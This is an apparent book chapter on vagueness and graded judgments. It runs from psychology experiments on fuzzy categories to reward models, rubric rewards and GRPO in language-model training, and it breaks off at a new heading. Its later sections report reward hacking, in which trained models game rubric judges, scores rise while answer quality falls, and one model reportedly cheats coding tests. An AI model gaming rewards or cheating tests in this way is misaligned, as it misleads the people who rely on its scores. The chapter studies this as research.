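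McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, used nouns instead. Thirty students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, in two separate sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and gave the same answers both times. For items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers. Another 24 students had rated how typical each item was of its category, and most of the disagreement was about items rated moderately typical. McCloskey and Glucksberg took this as evidence that natural categories are fuzzy sets.

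*Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) plots the share of yes answers against typicality for 482 of these items. The curve is S-shaped. It stays near 0 for very atypical items, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 1. Hampton thinks typicality and membership both depend on how similar an item is to a prototype, a mental representation of the central cases. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership rises only within a borderline zone. This explains why robins can be more typical birds than penguins even though both are clearly birds.

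Hampton also gives a formula for an S-shaped curve that reaches 0 and 1 without corners. Let *S* be an item's similarity to the prototype, and let membership rise from 0 at *S*₀ to 1 at *S*₁. In the upper half of that zone,

membership = 1 − 2 × [(*S*₁ − *S*) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀)]²,

and the lower half mirrors it. If nearness to the station plays the part of similarity, with the zone again running from 300 to 1,300 metres, a hotel at 600 metres gets 1 − 2 × 0.3² = 0.82 instead of 0.7. A hotel at 1,200 metres gets 0.02 instead of 0.1, and one at 800 metres keeps its 0.5. So a designer who treated shares of yes answers as degrees would have some reason to prefer this curve to the straight line.

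Douven and colleagues tested degrees of membership more stringently by predicting them from other judgments. They had people locate the typical blues and greens in a colour space, then used Decock and Douven's construction to calculate how blue each shade in between should be. The predictions agreed well with how blue or green people judged those shades to be.

The method is harder to apply to words like "tall", which have no most typical case because a building can always be taller. Steven Verheyen and Paul Égré tried it on "short", "tall", "cheap" and "expensive" in *Typicality and graded membership in dimensional adjectives* (2018). They found that its predictions improved when they let cases count as typical to a degree. These studies are good evidence that graded judgments have a stable structure, but they don't show that this structure reflects degrees of truth.

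### How odd is 447?

Psychologists had often treated graded ratings as a sign that a category has no sharp boundary. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, checked this by running the same tests on categories with sharp boundaries. They compared four ordinary categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) with four that have definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

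In their first experiment, people rated how good an example of its category each item was, from 1 for the best examples to 7 for the worst. The ratings varied within the defined categories too. For example, 3 averaged 1.6 as an odd number, and 447 averaged 3.7. In the second experiment, people were faster to confirm that an item belonged to its category when it was a good example, in both kinds of category.

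The third experiment checked whether these people might have been confused about odd numbers. New participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They said that being an odd number was not, and then graded the odd numbers anyway.

Graded ratings are not enough to establish degrees of truth. People rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, but "447 is odd" is just as true as "3 is odd". Armstrong and colleagues suggest that people have both a core definition of a concept and a quicker procedure for recognizing examples, and that the ratings reflect the quicker procedure. An assistant that treated such ratings as degrees of truth would penalize a capsule hotel for being unusual, although it is clearly a hotel.

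A defender of degrees can reply that the participants rated how good the examples were, not how true it was that they belonged to the category. When asked about membership, they gave the right answer for odd numbers. The reply is fair, so a designer should ask whether "close" applies to a hotel, not whether the hotel is a good example of a close one. But even yes-or-no answers about membership can still vary with typicality when the boundary is sharp. Later research found that educated adults are more likely to call a figure a triangle when it is equilateral than when it is scalene, with sides of three different lengths.

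Ignorance of a boundary can also look like vagueness. In 1999, Nicolao Bonini and colleagues asked some Italian speakers for the smallest height that makes a man tall and others for the greatest height at which he is not tall. The answers averaged about 180 and 162 centimetres, leaving an 18-centimetre gap. Hampton reports that the same kind of gap appeared when people were asked about being above average height, which has an exact boundary they don't know. Bonini and colleagues concluded that people treat "tall" as having an exact boundary too. That conclusion is too strong, because the two kinds of judgment can produce the same gap for different reasons. But an epistemicist can accept every curve in these experiments, so the curves can't show whether truth comes in degrees.

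### Three ways to get 0.7

Hampton imagines a survey in which 60% of people say that chess is a sport and 40% say that it isn't. He warns against concluding that chess is a sport to degree 0.6. Each person might be uncertain and say yes with a probability of 0.6, or 60% might be sure that chess is a sport and the rest sure that it isn't.

A figure of 0.7 for "this hotel is close" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that each person is inclined to degree 0.7 to call the hotel close, that 70% of people say yes, or that one person says yes 70% of the time. Suppose four groups of ten people rate the hotel from 0 to 1 and also have to say yes or no:

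| Group | Ratings today | Share saying yes today | How often one person says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| firm but divided | 1 from seven people, 0 from three | 70% | always or never |
| lukewarm and lenient | 0.7 from everyone | 100% | always |
| lukewarm and strict | 0.7 from everyone | 0% | never |
| changeable | 1 or 0, depending on the day | about 70% | 70% |

The average rating is about 0.7 in every row, so a designer who records only averages can't tell the groups apart. The difference matters when an assistant is booking for one traveller. If she belongs to one of the lukewarm groups, 0.7 describes how well the hotel fits her own use of "close". If she belongs to the divided group, 0.7 is the probability that she considers the hotel fully close, and the assistant could find out whether she does by asking her once. Asking a changeable traveller helps less because she may answer differently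 tomorrow.

The students in McCloskey and Glucksberg's study sometimes changed their answers between sessions, but less often than they disagreed with one another. Hampton infers that the share of yes answers reflects both firm differences between people and uncertainty within each person. He also reports an experiment in which people could call an item's membership "intermediate" and then choose a reason. Their choices were evenly divided between ignorance, ambiguity, and not knowing whether to take the category in a broad or a narrow sense. So even one person's intermediate answer need not express a degree of truth.

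Some of the disagreement between people is systematic. Verheyen, Dewil and Égré (2018), in *Subjectivity in gradable adjectives*, showed people human figures of various sizes and found that taller people required more height before calling a figure tall, and heavier people required more weight before calling one heavy. Basketball players would presumably give a man of 1.8 metres a lower score for "tall" than jockeys would. If strong walkers also have more generous standards for "close", the hotel's 0.7 depends on who answered.

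One person's inconsistency is no better a measure of degrees of satisfaction. The philosopher Paul Égré models a vague judgment as a noisy impression of a quantity, which the person compares with her own cut-off. Suppose a traveller's cut-off for "close" is 650 metres and her impressions of distance are typically off by 100 metres (one standard deviation). She will call a hotel at 600 metres close about 69% of the time. If a map reduces her error to 10 metres, she will call it close practically every time, though neither the distance nor her cut-off has changed. In this case, the 69% measured how badly she judges distances. In practice her cut-off probably fluctuates too, and a map wouldn't prevent that.

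Hampton thinks that people who judge how far a word applies are partly estimating how other speakers would use it. On this view, the share of people who answer yes is a reasonable measure of graded membership, because membership has no deeper basis than usage. He admits that nobody yet has a theory that would make the sizes of differences in membership meaningful, but he compares this to temperature before thermometers, when people could say only that one thing was hotter than another. The comparison suggests that psychologists might one day measure these differences, but a rating of 0.7 can't be used as a cardinal quantity today.

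### What people do with "and"

If ratings measured degrees of truth, they could show which rule people use to combine them. In 1977, Gregg Oden asked people to show how true a statement was by sticking a pin in a board labelled "absolutely false" at one end and "absolutely true" at the other. They judged single statements and pairs joined by "and" or "or". For "and", multiplying the two single judgments predicted the joint judgment better than taking the lower one.

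Other experiments gave different results. Ulrich Thole, Hans-Jürgen Zimmermann and Peter Zysno (1979) had people rate objects as metallic, as containers and as metallic containers. Neither the minimum nor the product fitted the ratings well, though the minimum did somewhat better. This result led Zimmermann and Zysno to propose their partly compensating rule a year later. In 1989, researchers in Japan asked thirty people to judge statements joining two to five parts. The minimum fitted better than both the product and the average, but the parts other than the lowest-rated one seemed to have some influence too.

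The experiments can't distinguish all the rules, because the rule that fits depends on what degree each pin position stands for. Suppose someone places pins at 0.905 and 0.819 for two statements and at 0.741 for both together. If the positions are themselves the degrees, she seems to be multiplying, because 0.905 × 0.819 ≈ 0.741. But if 0.905 stands for a degree of 0.9, 0.819 for 0.8 and 0.741 for 0.7, she is following the Łukasiewicz rule, because 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A conversion from positions to degrees that keeps the pins in the same order can turn one rule into the other, as long as the degrees of the two statements add up to at least 1.

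The minimum is easier to test because it predicts that the third pin will be exactly where the lower of the other two is, however people use the board. Oden's results are therefore clearer evidence against the minimum than for the product.

Some results don't fit any of these rules. Hampton had separate groups judge whether items such as castles, tents and phone boxes were buildings, dwellings, buildings that are dwellings, or buildings that are not dwellings. People often accepted an item in a compound category more readily than the judgments about the simple categories should have allowed. In another of his experiments, 60% of people considered mushrooms vegetables and nobody considered them fruit, yet everyone put them in "fruits or vegetables". The maximum, the Łukasiewicz "or" and the laws of probability all predict 60%.

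Hampton explains this by proposing that people build a new prototype for the compound instead of combining two judgments. The prototypical pet fish lives in a home like a pet but is cold and slimy like a fish. "Fruits or vegetables" may similarly bring to mind whatever a greengrocer sells, which includes mushrooms. If this is right, someone who hears "a quiet hotel close to the station" may picture a certain kind of hotel and judge how well each candidate matches it, without using a rule to combine closeness with quiet.

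Nicholas Smith, who defends truth-functional degrees, replies differently to some of this evidence. Critics of fuzzy logic have argued that a perfectly red apple is a better example of "red apple" than of "apple", whereas no t-norm gives a compound a higher degree than either of its parts. Smith objects, with many others, that this confuses typicality with truth. The apple is an apple to degree 1 and a red apple to degree 1, however good an example of each it is. His reply works for the apple but less well for the mushrooms, because people there were judging membership.

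The probabilistic theories do better when the parts are closely linked. Hampton describes an experiment in which people classified two colours near the border between blue and purple at the same time. In nearly 6,000 trials, they violated the order of the colours only 8 times, for instance by calling a shade blue while denying that a bluer one was. We should expect this if people apply one sharpening to both shades. The minimum would give some truth to "this shade is blue and the bluer one is not", but people almost never judged the pair that way. With ordinary categories such as fruit, however, Hampton found that people's judgments of two borderline items were effectively independent, which gave no sign of a shared sharpening.

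### "Tall and not tall"

Fine took it as obvious that a borderline case can't be both pink and not pink, or both tall and not tall. In 2011, Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, tested whether other people find it obvious. They showed 76 undergraduates a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5′4″ to 6′6″, and gave them four statements about each man in random order. The middle man, at 5′11″ (1.8 metres), was the clearest borderline case:

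| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| he is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| he is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| he is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| he is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted the contradiction than rejected it, and acceptance fell on either side of this man. At first this seems to support using the minimum for "and" and 1 − *a* for "not", which together make borderline contradictions up to half true.

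On closer inspection, the results don't fit the minimum. If the shares of "true" answers are degrees, the minimum predicts 25% for the contradiction, the product about 12%, and the Łukasiewicz rule 0, all far below the observed 44.7%. Individual students' answers are even harder to reconcile with these rules. Of the 34 who called "tall and not tall" true, only one also called both "tall" and "not tall" true, and eleven called both false. No t-norm makes a conjunction truer than either of its parts, so anyone who calls a statement true whenever its degree passes some fixed level should accept both parts if they accept the conjunction.

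Alxatib and Pelletier explain the pattern by how people interpret one another in conversation. A student who is asked whether a borderline man is tall assumes that the question is whether he is tall by every reasonable standard, so she can deny both that he is tall and that he is not tall. Calling him both tall and not tall would be pointless on that strict reading, so she takes it to mean that he is tall by some standards and not by others. Hampton suggests something similar about chess, which people can call both a sport and not a sport because it is competitive but involves little physical exertion. On either explanation, the students who accepted the contradiction weren't reporting that it was partly true.

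David Ripley's experiment, also from 2011, used a word close to the traveller's own. He showed 149 students pairs of a circle and a square at seven different distances and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with sentences such as "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". The most common pattern was low agreement when the shapes were very close or very far apart and higher agreement in between. Average agreement peaked around the middle of the scale, about where taking the minimum would put it. This result fits the minimum better than any other result on contradictions.

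Smith doubts that Ripley's results can be grouped with Alxatib and Pelletier's, because Ripley asked how far people agreed and they asked what was true. Someone may half agree with a sentence because she sees what the speaker is getting at, without thinking it half true. Smith's point about competence with the words also applies here. Ripley replied that experimenters can't dismiss people's discomfort with borderline cases as unreliable, since it is part of what they are studying. Smith answers that he never objected to the discomfort. If he is right about competence, though, the experiments can neither support nor refute the minimum, and a fuzzy logician who uses Smith's argument against Fine shouldn't cite Ripley's curve in favour of fuzzy logic.

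Phil Serchuk, Ian Hargreaves and Richard Zach (2011) tested another way to explain such answers, on which people confuse "tall" with "definitely tall". This would explain, without any change to classical logic, why so many students accepted "neither tall nor not tall", since a borderline man is neither definitely tall nor definitely not tall. In a survey of 350 undergraduates in Calgary, Serchuk and colleagues found that people did not treat "tall" and "definitely tall" alike. Smith objects that each student saw both versions, so the questionnaire may have drawn attention to the difference. Serchuk and colleagues had pointed to another of their experiments, with 164 students, in which each person saw only one version. Smith takes this as a concession that the larger survey was flawed, and he also doubts that ordinary speakers' reactions to sentences with "definitely" are a good guide. The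 dispute concerns supervaluationism and its rivals, and its outcome would give no reason to prefer one combination rule for degrees to another.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Companies now collect human ratings on a large scale to check AI models that grade other models' answers. They usually have several people judge each answer, combine the verdicts into one label that they treat as correct, and count how often the grading model agrees with it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many items have no single correct label. An answer may be "helpful" on one reasonable reading of the instructions and not on another.

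They distinguish two ways of asking. A forced choice makes the rater pick one option, while a response set lets her mark every option she finds reasonable, including both yes and no. Suppose 70% of raters say yes in a forced choice. It could be that 70% find only "yes" reasonable and 30% find only "no" reasonable. It could also be that 40% find only "yes" reasonable, 20% find only "no" reasonable, and 40% find both reasonable. If three-quarters of that last group pick yes when forced, the total is still 40% + 30% = 70%. The forced-choice percentage therefore also reflects how people break ties and any slips of attention, and a grading model may break ties differently.

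The choice of method has practical effects. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate comments for toxicity and compared ways of choosing the best one. The model they chose with the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose by accounting for multiple reasonable answers. A simple improvement is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. For "close", this would distinguish a hotel that everyone considers borderline from one that people confidently disagree about. It still wouldn't show whether "close" is true of a borderline hotel to degree 0.4 or 0.7.

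Forcing a verdict has drawbacks even when the verdict is defensible. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that when a model must decide whether a borderline case meets a criterion, it makes a value judgment that looks like a plain application of the rules. The verdict also hides the difficulty of the case, which might have prompted people to reconsider the criterion.

### Language models as raters

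A designer could skip the survey and ask a language model how well "close" fits each hotel. The available comparisons suggest that models grade vague words somewhat as people do. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used 24 scales from 0 to 100, each between two opposites such as "quiet place" and "loud place". The strongest models' judgments correlated highly with people's, while smaller models did worse. *VAQUUM* (2025) asked models that process both images and text how appropriate statements with words such as "few" and "many" were for a picture, for example "there are many horses". People's judgments depend on the number of horses and on other factors, such as how much of the picture the horses fill. The models followed the human pattern to some extent, and those trained to follow instructions generally came closer.

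These studies compare models with human ratings, so any ambiguity in the ratings also affects the results. An average rating of 0.7 may come from a divided group, and whether a statement is appropriate isn't quite the same as how true it is. A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's but differ greatly in value. Suppose a model always gives half the human rating plus 0.5. Its ratings correlate perfectly with people's and rank every hotel correctly, so an assistant could use them to find the closest one. But a hotel five kilometres away, which people rate 0, gets 0.5 from the model, so an assistant told to reject anything below 0.5 would accept it.

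## Are the graded rewards used to train AI models degrees of satisfaction?

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, a scoring program gives each answer a number called a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a request like "suggest a quiet hotel close to the station", developers often use soft reward targets, which are rewards or labels that can fall between failure and success. Whether a reward of 0.7 is a degree of satisfaction depends on how the developers produced it.

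### Scores from preferences

Many scoring programs learn from comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A program called a reward model then learns to give each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*) such that

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = *s*(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)),

where *s*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the standard basis for reward models.

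Suppose 70% of people prefer a hotel 600 metres from the station to one at 800 metres. The formula fixes the gap between the hotels' scores at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The scores could be 0.85 and 0, or 100.85 and 100, because adding the same number to both leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

The 70% isn't the degree to which either hotel is close. Hotels 50 and 250 metres away might also split people 70 to 30, though both are close to degree 1, and so might hotels four and five kilometres away, though both are close to degree 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero of the scale is arbitrary for each request, so a high score doesn't mean that an answer is good in absolute terms. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), anyone who needs the probability that an answer is correct, for example to decide which answers to block, has to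 add a separate calibration step.

Preference scores also have no maximum. Whenever 70% of people prefer a new answer to an old one, the new answer's score is 0.85 higher, however good the old answer was. A model that maximizes such a score resembles the assistant that cancelled a room 40 metres from the station to book one 35 metres away. A developer could compare every answer with a fixed reference answer and use *s* to turn the difference in scores into a number below 1. But that number would be the chance that a person prefers the answer to the reference, and almost any answer would get 0.99 if the reference were bad enough.

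Sometimes no scores fit people's choices. If 70% prefer hotel A to hotel B and 70% prefer B to C, the formula implies that about 84% prefer A to C. But people may notice different features in each pair, so most may choose C over A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that exact scores exist only if the score gaps implied by people's choices add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. When they don't, practitioners fit scores anyway. Even a good fit doesn't prove that the scores measure satisfaction, because a consistent bias towards familiar formats would fit the formula perfectly.

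### Shares of raters

If seven out of ten raters call a hotel close, a developer can label it 0.7 instead of "yes". Machine learning researchers call this a soft label. As the last chapter explained, the 0.7 may reflect firm disagreement as easily as a borderline case. Soft labels can still help in supervised training, where a model learns to reproduce given labels. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which soft labels from several raters made this training more accurate and more stable.

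A model that learns to reproduce a label of 0.7 should output 0.7, but a model whose reward is the share of people who want its answer should learn to give the most popular one. Suppose 60% of travellers want the quiet hotel and 40% want the close one. If the model suggests the quiet one with probability *p* and the close one otherwise, its average reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1. So the model should always suggest the quiet hotel and never the one that 40% of travellers want.

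One remedy is to penalize the model for repeating itself, so that its answers spread out in the same proportions as people's. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on survey questions on which people disagree, using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that compares each sampled answer with the other answers to the same question. With two samples per question, the penalty had no effect, because two identical answers lost the same amount and the penalty cancelled out when GRPO compared them. The model converged on the majority answer, and its squared error relative to the distribution of people's answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward instead reduced the error to 0.08.

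A share can also be low because few people thought of an answer. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films, books and music using requests on Reddit. Film requests in their data drew replies from an average of 5.3 people, and 88% of the suggested titles were named by only one person. A film that one person in five names gets a share of 0.2, but it may suit the request perfectly. Li and colleagues therefore gave full credit to any title that at least one person had named. An earlier method had scored each list against one randomly chosen person's reply, and that random choice accounted for 85% of the variation in the training signal. Pooling the replies matched that method's results with 25% to 53% as many training steps. In a test with their smallest model, rewarding the average share worked about as well as giving full credit, so the fractions seem to have added little.

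### A judge model's "yes"

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model judge the answers. They can ask it whether an answer follows the instruction and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the reward.

If a judge model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for the hotel at 600 metres, the 0.7 may reflect a judgement that the hotel is a borderline case, uncertainty about the distance, or a prediction that 70% of people would say yes. A developer could distinguish some of these cases by giving the judge a map. If the probability then moves to nearly 0 or 1, the 0.7 mostly reflected uncertainty about the distance. If it stays at 0.7, it may still reflect uncertainty about how people use "close".

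*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses explicit scores instead. Its method turns an instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions, and a judge model scores an answer from 0 to 100 on each question. Averaging 25 scores per question makes the result steadier.

When a program can check a condition exactly, the method averages the program's score, which is either 0 or 100, with the judge's score. Suppose an instruction requires the letter R at least three times, and an answer contains it twice. The program gives 0. If the judge miscounts and gives 80, the item gets 40. But "the answer contains at least three Rs" isn't vague, and it is false of this answer. The item gets 40 only because the judge made a mistake and the program didn't.

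The method then takes a weighted average of the checklist scores to decide which of two answers is better. It trains only on the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question. The training uses only which answer won, so the model would not have learned how much better that answer was even if every score had been a true degree of satisfaction.

### Rubrics with partial credit

Developers call a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer a rubric. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training as well as testing. A language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge model decided whether an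 answer met each criterion, and the reward was

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Suppose a hotel suggestion is graded on three criteria: naming a hotel within walking distance of the station (essential), describing the noise at night (important) and giving the price (optional). An answer that meets all but the noise criterion gets (1.0 + 0.3) / (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.65.

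This 0.65 is a weighted progress count, like the seven bookings out of ten in the first chapter. The judge must call each criterion met or unmet, even one as vague as "uses clear language", so the score doesn't show when a response is a borderline case of meeting a criterion. The intermediate value comes from adding up the verdicts.

Different answers can also get the same total. An answer that only names a nearby hotel gets 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5, and one that describes the noise and price of a hotel in another city gets (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tries to avoid such ties by treating quality as a hidden trait and estimating it from which criteria an answer meets, much as statisticians estimate a student's ability from exam answers. But an estimate of general quality isn't the degree to which an answer satisfies one instruction. Rubrics do preserve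 more information than preferences. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one can work out which of two answers is better from their rubric verdicts, but can't work out which criteria either one met from a preference between them.

Other developers don't let an answer's strengths make up for a serious failure. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds up weighted, graded scores for each criterion, but sets the reward to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score between 0.5 and 1. Oddly, an answer with essential scores of 0.5 and 1 keeps its reward, while one with 0.9 and 0.9 gets nothing.

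Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving a judge model the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, instead of combining the criteria with a formula. On HealthBench, this raised scores by up to 31%, in relative terms, over training with a 1-to-10 rating and no rubric. The judge presumably weighs the criteria somehow, but by a rule that nobody chose or can inspect.

### The case for partial credit

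Graded rewards needn't be degrees of satisfaction to be useful. They help mainly by letting a model learn from answers that are all imperfect. If a model meets each of ten criteria with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 11% of the time. In a group of eight answers, there is a 40% chance that none passes, and a pass-or-fail reward then gives the model nothing to learn from. With twenty criteria, the chance that none passes is 91%. A reward that gives partial credit would nearly always score some of the eight higher than others.

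*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models to answer medical questions. When its method merged each rubric into a single condition that an answer either met or didn't, about two-thirds of the sampled groups of answers had identical rewards. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues for keeping partial credit to avoid such ties. Even in subjects with right answers, a pass-or-fail reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did better than either alone.

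The checklist method improved its model on all five tests of instruction following and general helpfulness, while training with two leading reward models helped on some tests and hurt on others. On one of the five, the share of answers meeting every condition rose by four percentage points, so giving partial credit during training can help a model meet every condition more often.

The strongest evidence against partial credit comes from *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trained the same model with three kinds of reward. Before training, 51.4% of the model's answers met every criterion. Rewarding the fraction of criteria met raised this to 53.6%, rewarding only complete success raised it to 58.1%, and an equal mixture of the two raised it to 55.7%. The test counted only complete successes, as the all-or-nothing reward did, and the judge's errors on individual criteria may have made the fractional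 reward noisier. But the fractional reward did best of the three on conversations where instructions carry over from earlier turns, with 64.4% against 56.4% for all-or-nothing. Partial credit seems most useful when complete success is rare, and less useful when a model already succeeds about half the time.

### How standardizing removes the degree

Before a model learns from its rewards, GRPO usually standardizes them within each group of answers to the same request. With *μ* for the group's mean reward and *σ* for its standard deviation, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the formula for the learning signal from an answer with reward *R* as

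signal = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*.

A positive signal makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. For groups of two, this gives:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Learning signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.70 and 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.01 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.10 and 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | none |

Gao and colleagues note that with two samples, only the sign of the difference between their rewards remains after standardization, so the model learns as much from a hotel that is slightly closer than another as from a perfect hotel next to a complete failure. The size of the gap also makes no difference in larger groups that contain just two different rewards, because, as *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, shifting or stretching all the rewards leaves the standardized values unchanged.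 *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) stresses that if every answer gets the same score, however high, the model learns nothing from the group.

With three or more different rewards, the relative sizes of the gaps still matter, so the method treats rewards as a cardinal scale. The choice of membership function can then determine what the model learns. The three degrees from the hotel lottery, 0.1, 0.6 and 1, have a mean of 0.57, so training makes the middle answer more likely. Squaring them gives 0.01, 0.36 and 1, with a mean of 0.46, so training makes the middle answer less likely.

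Standardizing also undermines saturation. Two hotels within 300 metres should both get 1, but a judge model might give one 0.98 and the other 0.99 because the second description is longer. Standardizing magnifies this small difference until it affects training as much as a large one would. Random differences would cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias towards length would push the model towards longer answers for as long as training continued.

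Several experiments have found problems of this kind. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that standardizing rewards helps when they are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. Li and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, standardizing can make one person's vote out of 40 count as much as a unanimous choice. However, it improved their results with their smallest model.

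*AlphaBet* (2026) measured the effect of standardizing on models that forecast events. It used scoring rules under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting her true probability. With standardizing, the forecasts became too extreme, though the models picked the right outcome about as often. A small example suggests why. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, one answer says 90% and another says 100%, and each loses the square of its error. If the event happens, the 90% answer loses 0.01 and the 100% answer loses nothing. If it doesn't, they lose 0.81 and 1. The 90% answer is better on average, because it does 0.19 better in one case out of ten and only 0.01 worse in the other nine. Standardizing makes both differences the same size, so training favours the 100% answer, which scores higher nine times out of ten.

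Developers can avoid much of this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares popular versions of the method by how they handle this division. Without the division, rewards of 0.70 and 0.72 give signals of −0.01 and +0.01, one-fiftieth the size of those from 0 and 1. The signals still don't show whether the answers were good or bad overall, because rewards of 0.10 and 0.12 give the same two signals.

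### When the score rises and quality doesn't

Several recent experiments suggest that the rewards stop tracking quality during training, which better arithmetic wouldn't fix. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave its medical models two scores. The coverage score counted the case-specific criteria that an answer met, much like the training reward. The appropriateness score used separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training with an ordinary weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that her baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

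The reward encouraged this. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the same criteria so that an answer earned credit only for meeting a whole group raised appropriateness to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a single requirement raised it to 36.8, and allowing partial credit within each group gave almost the same result, 36.3. Ending separate credit for each criterion therefore made a large difference, while grading the credit made almost none. Even the models trained with grouped criteria scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, though they covered more of what each case needed.

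Some of the gap between score and quality comes from weak judges. Yang and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with a weak judge and had a stronger one grade the same answers. The weaker judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If the weaker judge had only scored every answer too high by the same amount, the two scores would have kept rising together. Dropping a random third to half of the criteria at each step made the rubric harder to exploit, and in the science runs it raised the stronger judge's scores late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. Tests in *MetaRubric* (2026) suggest that a judge can go wrong by still crediting an answer for meeting a criterion after someone deletes the passage that met it.

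Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a better judge isn't enough. They compared their training judges with a panel of three leading models. The share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Even so, the model trained with the strong judge got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover. The panel preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of medical questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted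 content. Accuracy and brevity were largely unstated conditions, like keeping the workshop floor dry in the story of the broomstick.

This pattern predates rubrics. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models against learned reward models and found that, past a certain point, as the reward rose, the score from a separate "gold" reward model fell. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarizes this work and attempts to prevent the problem, such as combining several reward models.

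Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a simpler example in *FuRL*. They rewarded a simulated robot arm for how closely its camera image matched a written description of the task. When the task involved a window, the arm moved close to it but never touched the handle. Fu and colleagues call such rewards "fuzzy", meaning roughly right but wrong in detail. The reward measured how much the scene resembled success, even though the arm hadn't moved the window at all, so it wasn't fuzzy in Zadeh's sense.

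Pass-or-fail rewards can go wrong too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, report that on coding tasks with no honest solution, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. So these failures are evidence that optimizing a score, whether graded or pass-or-fail, can make it a worse measure of what it was meant to measure. They aren't evidence against grading itself.

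### Models that aim at the grader

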